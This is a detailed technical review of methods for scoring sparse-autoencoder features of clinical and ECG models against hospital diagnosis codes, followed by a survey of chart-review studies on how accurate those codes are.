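A trained dictionary produces thousands of feature activations for each note, and the hospital has already filed diagnosis codes for the same stay. Researchers can compare the two by computer, without asking a clinician to read the notes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue at length for this method and apply it to eleven language models.

### The case for codes

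A language model can name features by describing what makes each one fire, but its descriptions contain errors. To keep those errors out of their analysis, Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the diagnosis codes that trained coders already assign to hospital records. They accept that the codes mainly serve record-keeping and billing, but regard each one as an expert's judgement about the diagnostic concepts in a note. Hospitals also produce the codes in huge numbers, at no extra cost to researchers.

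Specialists also already maintain a hierarchy of the codes. Researchers in automated coding already treat the codes as ground truth. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add that the same method would suit any field that has an established classification of its records.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) applies a similar idea outside medicine. Its concepts are pairs of a grammatical position and a word, such as "actor" as the subject of a sentence, and it scores each feature by its AUC for one of these concepts. Because the concepts are known, the researchers don't have to guess what each feature means. Anyone can check whether "actor" is the subject by reading the sentence, but a diagnosis code also depends on coding rules and on documents outside the discharge summary.

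Vaidyanathan and colleagues acknowledge that the full codes may be too detailed for a model's activations to distinguish, and that the list for a stay often includes codes copied from an earlier stay or added for billing. They therefore use only each note's primary code and group the codes into 17 ICD-9 chapters. Using only the primary code removes many doubtful secondary codes, but also correct ones. If a patient with heart failure comes in for pneumonia, her note counts as respiratory only, and a heart failure feature that fires on it counts as wrong.

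Grouping the codes into chapters also weakens the argument from expertise, because much of a coder's skill lies in distinctions that are lost at that level, such as systolic versus diastolic heart failure. The researchers also call the codes "clinically validated", but they cite no study that compared codes with patients' charts.

### Codes as labels, outputs and names

Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the diagnosis code as a reference label. The language model never receives the code. A feature scores well if it is more active on notes with the code than on notes without it.

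In Wu and colleagues' work, the language model predicts diagnosis codes. Researchers can remove a feature and measure how the predicted probability of a code changes, which shows what the model relies on even when the code is wrong for the patient. In their initial experiments, Wu and colleagues tracked the top code that the hospital had assigned rather than the top code that the model predicted. They say this is why the drops in probability differed between their two sets of experiments.

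Mu and Chen use a language model to label each feature with an ICD-10 code, if one fits. The share of features that received a code therefore measures how often the model found a suitable label, not how often patients whose notes activate a feature have the disease that the code names. This method also relies on machine-written labels, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues want to avoid.

Wu and colleagues connected autoencoder features with ICD-9 codes on MIMIC notes two years before Vaidyanathan and colleagues described the use of filed codes for interpretability as new. The later paper's claim is therefore true only in a narrow sense.

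### How researchers score a feature

Vaidyanathan and colleagues get one score per note by averaging the language model's activations over all the note's tokens and passing the average through the dictionary. They reject the common alternative of using only the last token's activation because, in a left-to-right model, that activation mainly serves to predict the next word.

Averaging over a note favours features that are active throughout it. Suppose a wound infection feature fires at strength 5 on 20 tokens of a 5,000-token summary and is off everywhere else. Its highest activation is 5, but its average is 0.02. The Qwen dictionaries keep only the 100 strongest features, so when they receive the averaged activation, the feature for a briefly mentioned infection will probably be dropped, while a feature for the style of surgical notes is much more likely to be kept.

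The researchers then divide the notes into a selection half and an evaluation half. They should keep all of a patient's notes in the same half, because physicians copy text from one stay to the next. They calculate every feature's AUC on the selection half, pick the best feature for each chapter, and report that feature's AUC on the evaluation half.

The second half is necessary because some features will separate any group of notes by chance. Suppose 50 notes belong to a chapter and 4,000 do not. The AUC of a feature unrelated to the chapter then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. If a dictionary had 65,536 such features, all independent, the highest AUC would be about 0.68. With 500 notes in the chapter and 3,500 outside it, the highest would be only about 0.56. On new notes, the AUC of either feature would fall back to about 0.5.

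Researchers can also shuffle the chapter labels among the notes and repeat the whole search. If the procedure is sound, the features it picks should score close to 0.5 on the evaluation half. However, a real chapter groups notes by ward, physician and template as well as by disease, and shuffling destroys all of these groupings at once. A score far above the shuffled one therefore shows that the feature tracks something associated with the chapter, but not necessarily the disease. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used shuffled labels in their transfer test and as a control for steering, but relied on the two halves for their main AUCs.

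### One feature for each chapter

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested five Qwen models and six Gemma models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. At the best layer of each model, the best single feature for a chapter reached an AUC of 0.80–0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70–0.90 in the Gemma models. Some of this difference may be because the Gemma dictionaries have fewer features to choose from, with 16,384 each compared with 65,536 to 131,072 for Qwen.

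For comparison, the researchers trained a linear probe, a classifier that uses every number in the activation. It reached an AUC of 0.90–0.93 on ten of the eleven models. They conclude that one feature captures most of what a linear classifier can find. This is fair for the best Qwen models, but the lowest feature AUC for Gemma, 0.70, is only half as far above chance as a probe AUC of 0.90. The probe is also not the strict upper limit they suggest, because it had to learn thousands of weights from about 4,300 notes, and more notes would probably have improved it.

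The AUC differed little between the two halves. For Qwen3-8B-Base, it fell from 0.886 on the half used to select the feature to 0.881 on the half used to evaluate it, so luck in choosing the feature explains very little of the result.

The researchers' methods section describes splitting the notes into halves by patient, but an appendix labels the main results as a split by note and presents the patient split as a stricter extra check. They report both splits only for Qwen3-8B-Base, where the patient split gave an AUC of 0.877. Having notes from the same patient in both halves therefore cannot explain much of the AUC, at least for that model.

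The results are much less certain for the small chapters. The researchers list only 78 notes for congenital anomalies and 89 for diseases of the sense organs, so the evaluation half has about 40 notes from each. With 39 notes, an AUC of 0.88 would have a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.07. The researchers plot one curve per model rather than one per chapter, so readers can't tell whether the results for some chapters are far worse than the average.

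### What makes these features fire

A high AUC could come from note length or from the names of diseases. To rule out these explanations, Vaidyanathan and colleagues took the ten features with the highest AUC for each chapter and counted how many fired on each of several kinds of text. The table shows the ranges for the Qwen models.

| Text | Features that fire, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Full notes from the chapter | 10.0 |
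| A diagnosis on its own, such as "acute myocardial infarction" | 2.0–2.7 |
| The chapter's title | 1.3–2.9 |
| Full notes from the adjacent chapter | 0.3–0.6 |
| Sentences about geography, sports and food | 0–0.016 |

They infer that the features respond to the clinical situation in a note rather than its vocabulary. The low count for adjacent chapters suggests that the features are not general detectors of medical text. But respiratory and circulatory notes also use different words, so a feature that responds to vocabulary would pass this test too.

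The diagnosis names are also a weak test, because a feature can stay off for them and still be a vocabulary feature. For example, a feature that fires on "furosemide", a drug that removes excess fluid, would separate circulatory notes from most others but stay off for "acute myocardial infarction". A bare diagnosis also has only a few tokens, while the researchers chose these features for their behaviour on averages over thousands of tokens.

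The count of 10.0 for full notes is doubtful. The researchers write that full notes activate all ten features "by construction", since they picked the features for their high AUC on such notes. But a feature can have a high AUC without firing on every note that has the code. The invented heart failure feature had an AUC of 0.85 and fired on only 80 of the 100 notes with the code.

The count is also hard to reconcile with the AUCs. If a feature fired on every note in its chapter and on only 6% of notes from the adjacent chapter, it would rank notes from the two chapters correctly at least 94% of the time. The AUC against all other chapters is at most 0.92, so distant chapters would have to be harder to distinguish from the feature's own chapter than the adjacent one is. Perhaps the researchers counted firing on single tokens but calculated the AUC from averaged notes. Without a measured count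 for full notes, the size of the drop to bare diagnoses is unknown.

The notes also state the diagnosis. The researchers kept every section of the summary, including Discharge Diagnosis, for the classification task in their steering experiments, and they describe no step that removed that section for the AUC tests. The longest notes may have lost it, because most of the models received at most 8,192 tokens and the researchers cut the end off longer notes.

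A 20-token diagnosis list supplies only 0.4% of the tokens averaged over a 5,000-token note, so the list alone probably does not produce the AUC. But physicians also name the disease, its drugs and its tests in the history and in the account of the stay, so deleting one section would leave most of this vocabulary in place.

The AUCs are nearly the same from the earliest layers to the late ones, which also suggests that the features reflect vocabulary. In the earliest layers, a token's activation mostly reflects the token itself, because the model has not yet combined it with much of the surrounding text. The average activation over a note is therefore close to a word count. Vaidyanathan and colleagues interpret the similar AUCs as a sign of a reusable circuit that carries information about the chapter through the whole network. A simpler explanation is that word counts already separate the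 chapters well. The researchers compared their features with a linear probe and with the raw difference between average activations, but not with a classifier based on word counts.

Researchers could do much to settle whether a feature reflects only vocabulary by scrambling the word order in each note. If the feature's AUC stayed the same, vocabulary alone would be enough to produce it. They could also replace the names of diseases, drugs and procedures with neutral placeholders. A feature that still separated the diagnosis-code chapters would be much better evidence that the model represents the clinical situation.

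### Transfer to patients' questions

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also applied the chapter directions from the discharge summaries, without any refitting, to text from a collection of patients' questions. They report how much of the AUC above chance survives:

retention = (AUC on questions − 0.5) / (AUC on summaries − 0.5)

| Model | AUC on questions | AUC on summaries | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
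| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.815 | 0.868 | 86% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 0.756 | 0.845 | 74% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 0.709 | 0.823 | 65% |
| II-Medical-8B | 0.646 | 0.691 | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.630 | 0.792 | 45% |

None of 2,000 random shuffles of the labels did as well as the real labels for any of the five models. Patients don't use hospital templates or section headings, so the transfer is good evidence that the directions reflect more than the layout of MIMIC notes. It is weaker evidence that they reflect more than vocabulary, because a patient who asks about heart failure will often use the words "heart failure".

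Retention can also make a weak result look strong. II-Medical-8B has an AUC of only 0.646 on the questions, but its retention is the second highest because its AUC on summaries is also low. Elsewhere, the researchers report a held-out AUC of 0.881 for the same model on summaries. Against that figure, its retention would be 38% and Qwen3-8B-Base's would be 34%. The higher AUCs may come from single features rather than chapter directions, but the researchers do not explain the gap. They also do not explain how the questions got their chapter labels. Hospital coders do not code patients' questions, so the main argument for using codes would not apply to these labels.

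### The printed chapter table

Vaidyanathan and colleagues list the name, code range and number of notes for each of their 17 chapters in an appendix. The first five agree with the official ICD-9-CM chapters. The official sixth chapter, 320–389, covers both the nervous system and the sense organs, but the appendix lists the sense organs separately, under the next range, so from 390 onward every name is paired with the range after its correct one.

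| Code range | Name in the study | Official chapter | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320–389 | Nervous system | Nervous system and sense organs | 568 |
| 390–459 | Sense organs | Circulatory system | 89 |
| 460–519 | Circulatory system | Respiratory system | 1,000 |
| 520–579 | Respiratory system | Digestive system | 1,000 |
| 580–629 | Digestive system | Genitourinary system | 897 |
| 630–679 | Genitourinary system | Pregnancy and childbirth | 734 |
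| 680–709 | Pregnancy and childbirth | Skin | 124 |
| 710–739 | Skin | Musculoskeletal system | 203 |
| 740–759 | Musculoskeletal system | Congenital anomalies | 456 |
| 760–779 | Congenital anomalies | Perinatal conditions | 78 |
| 780–799 | Perinatal conditions | Symptoms and ill-defined conditions | 198 |
| 800–999 | Symptoms and ill-defined conditions | Injury and poisoning | 785 |

Ordinary hypertension (401.9), for example, falls in the range the researchers label "sense organs". Their list also has no chapter for injuries, although the selection rules for their clinician study refer to one.

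The error may be only in the appendix, or the researchers may have used the printed ranges to label the notes. Neither possibility fully fits the counts. If they used the printed ranges, only 89 notes would have a circulatory disease as the primary diagnosis, which is hard to believe for a hospital where such diseases are common. If they grouped the notes correctly by name, 198 notes would have a condition that arises around birth as the primary diagnosis, although MIMIC-IV covers adults.

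One result suggests that most of the names are right. The researchers asked the models to choose each note's chapter from a list of these names and ranges, and Qwen3.5-27B gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.581. Only about 40% of the notes belong to the first six chapters, so a model that chose by name would rarely be correct on the other 60% if all the later names were wrong. This isn't conclusive, because Qwen3.5-27B could have used the code ranges instead.

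If the researchers used the printed ranges, the groups of notes are sound, because each range is a complete official chapter, and the AUCs still measure how well features separate real chapters. But the names attached to the features would be wrong, so the test with chapter titles would have checked respiratory features against the words "Diseases of the Circulatory System". Few features would fire, which would look like evidence that they don't respond to vocabulary. If only the printed ranges are wrong, the labels may be fine, but the models received a misleading list in the classification task. The chapter mapping in the study's code would show which ranges the researchers used.

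The note counts in the full table add up to 9,217, but the researchers give a total of 8,617. The difference is exactly 600, so a single wrong digit in one count could explain it. Such an error would have little effect on an average AUC, but it could matter for the affected chapter.

The researchers also describe the codes as ICD-9, although MIMIC-IV uses ICD-10 for its later stays. They do not report whether they left out those stays or converted the codes to ICD-9. Conversion would add another source of error to the labels.

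### When the codes are part of the input

Some models process the coded record instead of the physician's prose. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) studies FlatASCEND, a model with 14.5 million parameters that represents each clinical event as one token, such as "MED:METFORMIN" for a diabetes drug or "DX:SEPSIS" for a sepsis diagnosis. Scoring a feature of this model against the sepsis code would prove very little, because a feature that only detects the sepsis token could get a nearly perfect AUC.

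On INSPECT, a set of outpatient records, 45.7% of the features at the input, the earliest layer, fired on only one type of token. The dictionary has 3,072 features for a vocabulary of 220 tokens, or about 14 per token, which is more than enough for each token to have its own. By layer 6, only 0.5% of the features responded to a single type, and the average feature responded to about 30. One feature from layer 6 on MIMIC-IV fired mainly on high troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, and also on high white cell counts. This combination makes clinical sense, but no single ICD code corresponds to it.

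Sainsbury and colleagues avoided the circular comparison by testing whether the features predict death in hospital. They compared a classifier that uses the features with one that uses the model's full activations and one that only counts tokens. Orders for comfort care or the end of treatment often precede a death, so they can still leak the outcome into the input. Sainsbury and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only events from the first 48 hours.

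| Data and period | Features | Full activations | Token counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, whole stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| eICU, whole stay | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |

Using data from the whole stay, the features seem to be the best predictors in both intensive-care databases. Using only the first 48 hours, they do worse than the full activations and, on MIMIC-IV, worse than counting tokens. Discharge summaries could similarly inflate the features' scores, since physicians write them after they know the diagnosis. A fairer test for notes would score features on text from early in the stay against the codes filed at the end. MIMIC-IV-Note has no admission notes, but researchers could try this with its radiology reports.

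Sainsbury and colleagues also trained dictionaries from three random starts and matched the features across runs by direction. At layer 6, 21% of features had a close match in every run (a cosine above 0.7), compared with 42% at the input. A feature with a high AUC may therefore be missing from the next training run, although another feature might then predict the same diagnosis code.

*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026) applies autoencoders to a model trained on MIMIC-IV event streams and finds that feature activations align with held-out ICD phenotypes, which are groups of codes that define a condition. This is strong evidence if "held-out" means that the model never received the diagnosis codes for the hospital stays being tested. If the codes were in the input and the researchers held out only some patients, the features may just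 be detecting the codes.

The same study finds that the model's clinical categories differ from those of the ICD. Some single features appear to match known syndromes, which can combine signs from several organ systems. Scoring by chapter could underrate these features, because a medically accurate feature for a syndrome that affects the heart, lungs and kidneys could still have a mediocre AUC for each of the three chapters.

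### Labels from an ECG machine

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. In *CADENCE*, Duan, Naik, Al-Kindi and Qiu (2027) trained a BatchTopK dictionary with 8,192 features on a model that works directly on ECGs. They believe theirs is the first such study of a model for physiological signals, but Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026) had already applied TopK autoencoders to three models of electrical recordings from the brain in *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*.

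An ECG trace contains no words, so disease names cannot leak into the features. Diagnosis codes would also make fairly independent labels, because coders work from the clinical notes and do not interpret the trace themselves. Duan and colleagues took traces from MIMIC-IV-ECG and linked them to the hospital records to get each patient's age and survival, but they did not use the ICD codes. For the diagnoses, they searched the ECG machine's automatic report for keywords such as "atrial fibrillation". For features of the waveform, they applied cut-offs to the machine's own measurements.

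Across 16 of these findings, the best single feature had an average AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the best single number in the model's activations. The machine's software and the model analyse the same trace, so this shows that the features reproduce the software's reading. If the software mislabels another irregular rhythm as atrial fibrillation, a feature that makes the same error is counted as correct.

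The comparison also gives the dictionary a small advantage. Duan and colleagues picked the best feature using the same test ECGs on which they reported its AUC, and the dictionary had 8,192 candidates, compared with 768 numbers in the activation. With about 15,000 test ECGs, luck probably adds little for the common findings, and it would not explain a gap of 0.10.

The results show why a linear probe is useful alongside a single-feature score. For left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, the best feature scored only 0.68, but a probe that combined all the features scored 0.88, because the information was spread over several features in the dictionary. For atrial fibrillation, the best feature scored 0.95 and the probe 0.97, so one feature was nearly enough.

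Duan and colleagues then applied the same dictionary, without retraining, to PTB-XL, a collection of 21,799 ECGs from another country with diagnoses assigned by cardiologists. The best single feature had an average AUC of 0.825 for these diagnoses, compared with 0.720 for the best single number in the activations. The average is lower than the 0.88 on MIMIC, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the PTB-XL diagnoses are different and broader. The PTB-XL result is better evidence about patients' hearts because it does not depend on keywords from the machine's report.

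## Chart reviews that measure errors in diagnosis codes

A feature's score depends partly on how accurate the diagnosis codes are, and studies of sparse autoencoders largely assume they are accurate. Health researchers have measured the codes' accuracy since at least the 1970s, because they use the same codes to count diseases and compare hospitals. In a typical study, an expert reads the patient's chart, decides which diagnoses it supports and compares them with the codes the hospital filed.

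### How a chart review works

The researchers first draw a sample of hospital stays. The easiest method is to take only stays with a particular code, such as heart failure, and count how many of the charts confirm it. This gives the code's positive predictive value, but not its sensitivity, because the sample leaves out every patient the coders missed. To find those patients, reviewers must also read charts without the code, which is slow when the disease is uncommon. Suppose 1 in 100 patients has a disease and coders record it for 70% of them. Among 1,000 charts without the code, only about three belong to patients with the disease.

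This may be why researchers report sensitivity less often. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions* (Campbell, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 280 studies that checked codes against another source. Of these, 89% reported positive predictive value and 70% reported sensitivity.

Reviewers should not know which codes the hospital filed. Someone who has seen a sepsis code may look harder for signs of sepsis and accept weaker evidence. In a careful study, two reviewers judge each chart independently and a third person settles their disagreements (adjudication). Researchers often report reviewers' agreement as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

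Campbell and colleagues judged that 45% of the studies they reviewed had a high risk of bias in the reference standard, the source used to check whether the codes are correct. About half of the studies used medical charts as the standard, and 11% used other administrative data, which may contain the same mistakes as the codes.

Even a perfect chart review relies on the physician's diagnosis being correct. *Assessing the accuracy of administrative data in health information systems* describes a study without this limitation, in which 45 trained actors visited physicians and presented symptoms of four common outpatient conditions, so the researchers knew the correct diagnosis in advance. The data recorded the correct primary diagnosis for 57% of the visits. The physician made the wrong diagnosis in 13%, the form went missing in 8%, and someone entered the data incorrectly in 22%. A chart review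 would probably have missed most of the physicians' errors, because the wrong code would have matched the wrong diagnosis in the chart.

### How much accuracy varies between conditions

Across all conditions, the middle half of the results that Campbell and colleagues collected ranged from 44% to 91% for sensitivity and from 59% to 91% for positive predictive value. They describe the codes as moderately to highly accurate at identifying people who have a disease. That description is generous, because the codes missed more than half of the patients in about a quarter of the studies that measured sensitivity.

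Specificity, the share of patients without the disease who also lack the code, was mostly above 90%. High specificity is limited evidence of accurate coding, because most patients don't have a given disease and a coder who never used the code would still reach 100%.

The sensitivities differ widely between ICD-10 chapters and also within them:

| ICD-10 chapter | Middle half of sensitivities | Studies |
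|---|---|---|
| Endocrine, nutritional and metabolic (includes diabetes and obesity) | 18–94% | 7 |
| Infectious and parasitic (includes most sepsis codes) | 29–83% | 18 |
| Digestive system | 37–96% | 13 |
| Neoplasms | 70–100% | 21 |
| Eye | 89–100% | 3 |

Cancer codes are probably accurate because a tissue sample usually settles the diagnosis. The range for the endocrine chapter comes from only seven studies and mixes conditions as different as diabetes and obesity, so it isn't an estimate for either. Most of the 280 studies come from the United States (112) and Canada (74), and only two come from outside high-income countries.

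The results can differ almost as much for a single disease. Campbell and colleagues cite an earlier review of heart attacks in which the sensitivity of the codes ranged from 36% to 94%. The sensitivity depended on whether researchers counted only primary diagnoses, whether they required a "definite" heart attack with raised blood enzymes or accepted a "possible" one, and whether the patients were men or women.

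All the MIMIC-III patients spent time in intensive care, where sepsis is a common diagnosis. In the French study *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients*, an outside physician recoded the patients from their records. The total number of diagnoses stayed about the same, but the two sets of codes agreed only moderately, both overall and for septicemia (bloodstream infection) and shock.

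Primary diagnoses seem more reliable than secondary ones. In *Potential loss of revenue due to errors in clinical coding*, a senior coder recoded cases from a Malaysian teaching hospital and found errors in the primary diagnosis in 49.8% of cases and in the secondary diagnoses in 81.3%. A case can have several secondary codes, which gives more chances for an error, but kappa was also much lower for secondary diagnoses (0.11 against 0.50). This supports Vaidyanathan and colleagues' decision to use only primary codes, although those codes can also be wrong.

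A later Malaysian study, *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System*, found the principal diagnosis correctly coded in 76.4% of 445 cases. It cites a systematic review with a median accuracy of 83.2% and a range of 50.5–97.8%. That range is too wide to apply one hospital's figure to the Boston hospital that supplied MIMIC's data.

### Where the errors come from

O'Malley, Cook and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Diagnoses*, follow a hospital stay from admission to the final bill and list what can go wrong at each step. Their main example is stroke. A transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood supply to part of the brain, can be over in seconds, and when the paper was written no blood test or scan could confirm it. The diagnosis depended on what the patient remembered and what the physician asked, which left uncertainty that a coder could not remove later.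 Clinicians who assessed the same patients agreed on the diagnosis only 57% of the time, with a kappa just above 0.40.

The physician then has to put the diagnosis into words. One might write "intracerebral hemorrhage" and another "cerebrovascular accident" for the same patient. Both would be right, but the first leads to ICD-9 code 431 and the second to the vaguer code 436. Physicians also leave diagnoses out. O'Malley and colleagues report that in a study of 1,829 records from American veterans' hospitals, omissions made up over 40% of the physicians' errors. *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System* likewise found a strong association between complete discharge summaries and correct codes.

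Coders disagree even when they have the same record. Eleven experienced coders reviewed 471 records, knowing that someone would check their work, and each still differed on at least one item in more than half of the records. Clinicians who assign codes themselves do not clearly do better. In *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes*, a study of four public hospitals in Tasmania, reviewers rated 66.8% of clinicians' codes as accurate and 4.3% as incorrect. Most of the remaining codes were presumably too vague or incomplete. The reviewers agreed about accuracy on only 69.3% of the codes.

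Some errors involve only the order of the codes. O'Malley and colleagues describe a patient whose heart failure causes respiratory failure. The code for heart failure should come first. If a coder reverses the two, any study that uses only the first code will place the patient in the respiratory chapter instead of the circulatory one. O'Malley and colleagues suggest that sequencing errors may be the most common kind in hospital data, and say that most are not deliberate.

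Payment affects diagnosis codes because hospitals earn more for some diagnoses than for others. When O'Malley and colleagues wrote, changing a code from urinary tract infection to septicemia raised the payment by more than $2,000. Choosing a code because it pays more is called upcoding, and it falsifies the record. Payment also affects codes that bring in no money. For *MDACE*, Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) hired professional coders to recode MIMIC-III charts, and some of the coders left out symptoms and external causes of injury because billing does not require them.

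In the United States, a physician's bill must include a diagnosis that shows the service was medically necessary, as Cheng and colleagues explain. A physician who orders a scan for a suspected hernia therefore has a reason to enter the hernia code before seeing the result, although outpatient rules say to code the symptom instead. *Research Suggests Use of Billing Codes to Find Diagnoses*, in Healthcare Purchasing News, reports that 41,700 of 1.36 million patients had a hernia code. The researchers had scans for 28,600 of those 41,700 patients and found a hernia in only 36%. Codes entered before the scan could explain part of this mismatch. Scans can also miss small hernias, and surgeons may have repaired others before the scan, so the share of coded patients who really had a hernia could be higher.

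Copied text can make old conditions look current. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard* (Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson, 2020) cites estimates that 20–78% of clinicians copy sections from one note to another. If a coder mistakes a copied diagnosis for a current one, the hospital stay gets a false code. A chart review would count that code as a false positive, but the usual accuracy measures would not show that it came from copied text.

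Moving from ICD-9 to ICD-10 required hospitals to retrain coders, update software and convert old codes, and Campbell and colleagues note that each step can introduce errors. Grouping codes into chapters does not remove the problem, because some conditions changed chapter. For example, O'Malley and colleagues note that hemorrhage moved from the circulatory chapter to the one for signs and symptoms.

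### Undercoding in MIMIC-III

Searle and colleagues looked for diagnoses that physicians had written in MIMIC-III discharge summaries but coders had not recorded. They found a discharge diagnosis section in 92% of the summaries and ran MedCAT, a program that recognises medical terms, on those sections. The program linked phrases such as "HTN" to a medical concept and then to an ICD-9 code. They limited the program to the 400 most frequent codes, which make up 76% of assigned codes.

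A qualified clinical coder and a PhD student with no coding experience then checked up to ten of the program's predictions for each code. They accepted 96% of the predictions that matched an assigned code and 88% of those that did not. The researchers dropped any code that failed this check.

For each of the ten most frequent codes, between 0% and 35% of occurrences appeared to be missing. For unspecified hypertension (401.9), the figure was 16%, or 3,312 occurrences. Physicians also often listed sepsis, chronic kidney disease, anaemia and gastrointestinal bleeding without a matching code. Many of these conditions occur alongside the main reason for admission.

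These figures may be too high. A coder who sees both hypertension and kidney failure may use a combination code instead of 401.9, and the program would then wrongly report a missing hypertension code. Searle and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with septicemia, where a coder may have chosen a more specific code based on another part of the chart.

The search also covered only one section of each summary, so it could not find diagnoses that physicians mentioned elsewhere and coders missed. It did not measure false codes either, because a code with no match in the discharge diagnoses could be wrong or could have evidence elsewhere in the record.

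Longer diagnosis lists tended to have more codes that appeared to be missing, with a correlation of 0.50. Searle and colleagues suggest that coders working under time pressure miss more codes in complicated cases. This is plausible, but the program also has more phrases to match in a longer list, so it has more chances to propose a code the hospital did not assign.

Their results also show that much of the coding does not come from the discharge diagnosis list. The program found the three most frequent diagnoses, hypertension, coronary artery disease and heart failure, in the list for only 25–39% of the stays that had each code. It missed some abbreviations and synonyms, but the list probably doesn't mention heart failure for many patients with that code. For these patients, a feature has to respond to another part of the note to match the code.

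### Recoding 302 charts

Cheng and colleagues had professional coders recode 302 inpatient charts from MIMIC-III from scratch. The coders assigned ICD-10 codes and highlighted the text that supported each one. The researchers then converted the new codes to ICD-9 and compared them with the originals.

| | Codes |
|---|---|
| Original MIMIC-III codes | 5,250 |
| Original codes that the new coders confirmed | 2,370 (45.1%) |
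| Original codes that they did not confirm | 2,880 (54.9%) |
| New codes that they added | 1,044 |

An average chart had about 17 original codes. The new coders confirmed about eight of them and added three or four others. If the new codes were correct and complete, the original codes would have a positive predictive value of 45% and a sensitivity of 69%.

The new coders could look at the original codes, and when they had not accounted for one, they could search the chart again for evidence. This should have raised the agreement, which makes the 45% more surprising.

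But much of the disagreement may not come from coding errors. More than 37% of the stays had no operative notes in MIMIC-III, so the new coders could not confirm the procedures. Procedure codes make up 33% of the unconfirmed codes, and leaving those out raises the confirmed share to about 55%. Cheng and colleagues also point out that coding guidelines had changed since the original stays. The conversion from ICD-10 to ICD-9 may have caused some mismatches too, although they consider it reliable for 92% of the inpatient evidence. They mention another group that recoded 508 MIMIC discharge summaries and also found low agreement.

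For research on features, the highlighted text is at least as useful as the new codes. The highlighted passages average about two tokens, roughly the length of a diagnosis name, so researchers could test whether a feature fires on the evidence for a code or elsewhere in the note. They couldn't test this with only a code for the whole stay.

Discharge summaries contain 87% of the inpatient evidence, and physicians' notes contain most of the rest. The summaries may support more of the codes than this suggests, because the coders stopped once they had enough evidence for a code, so a passage they marked in another note could have an equivalent in the summary. In a second set of 52 charts, different coders applied the rules for physicians' fees and marked all the evidence they found. Only 28% of that evidence was in discharge summaries.

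*Code Like Humans* (2025) uses MDACE to test a coding system built from language models, because of doubts about MIMIC's own codes. It also cites the high agreement between the MDACE coders, 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect. That figure deserves less weight than it gets, because the coders reached it only after they had discussed their differences and a supervisor had decided the remaining ones. Before that, their agreement was 0.53, partly because they had highlighted the same evidence in different places. Both figures come from just three charts.

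### Stronger reference labels

Adjudicated charts are the most direct replacement for billing codes, but they are expensive. Searle and colleagues estimated that two coders would need about 115 weeks and $316,000 to recode all 52,726 MIMIC-III discharge summaries, assuming five minutes per summary. That assumption looks optimistic. In the MDACE project, which took two months, two coders coded the 302 inpatient charts. At that pace, one pair would need about 29 years for 52,726 charts, although the MDACE coders also read notes other than discharge summaries and highlighted evidence.

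Definitions based on measurements take much less work to apply than chart review, because a computer can check every patient. Acute kidney injury is a good candidate. A common definition requires creatinine to rise by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or to at least 1.5 times its usual level within a week. MIMIC has the blood tests, so researchers can apply the rule without reading a note. Obesity is even simpler to define, since it needs only height and weight.

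Measurement-based labels do not depend on a physician's wording or a coder's choices, but many patients have no earlier creatinine result to show their usual level. A patient can also meet the definition without any physician noticing or mentioning it. A feature that is inactive on that patient's note would then disagree with the label despite representing the text correctly. These labels are therefore better suited to claims about patients than to claims about text.

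When a code is unreliable, O'Malley and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of evidence. For stroke, they suggest using ICD-9 codes 433 to 436 to find possible cases, then confirming them from the charts with evidence such as earlier strokes, related procedures and the patient's abilities. For diabetes, a rule might require at least two of a diabetes code, a glucose-lowering drug and a high long-term blood sugar result. This would exclude a patient who had only a mistaken code, and include one whose diabetes the coder had missed if the other two were present.

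Every rule that combines codes with other information, such as drugs and tests, needs its own chart review, because drugs have more than one use and tests are sometimes missing. Campbell and colleagues left such rules out of their review, so their figures do not show how much the rules improve on codes alone. Rules that search the notes also create a problem for studies of features, because if a label requires the word "metformin", a feature that responds only to that word has an advantage.

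### Diagnoses extracted from MIMIC-IV notes

*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) turned 300,720 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV into tables, using fixed rules for the simple sections and Gemini language models for the harder ones. The tables include the physician's list of discharge diagnoses, divided into primary and secondary. Model fees totaled about €1,900, including €46 for the discharge diagnoses.

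Three medical doctors compared samples of the language models' output with the original text, in 171 cases per section. They found 97.1% of the discharge diagnosis items and 95.2% of the medical history items correct. Accuracy for the medical history was only 72.8% when counted by patient, because one wrong item can make a patient's whole history count as wrong. The doctors did not review what the fixed rules had extracted, and they saw the output beside the source, so the check was not blind. It also tested only whether the tables match the notes, so a physician's wrong diagnosis counts as correct if it was copied faithfully.

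The extracted lists average 3.3 diagnoses per stay, compared with 12.4 codes in the coded lists. Only 45% of the extracted diagnoses closely resembled the title of a code from the same stay. Schwethelm and colleagues compared wording rather than meaning, so the share that didn't match is not an error rate. Many of the mismatches they inspected came from different ways of describing the same condition, such as one phrase from a physician that corresponds to several codes.

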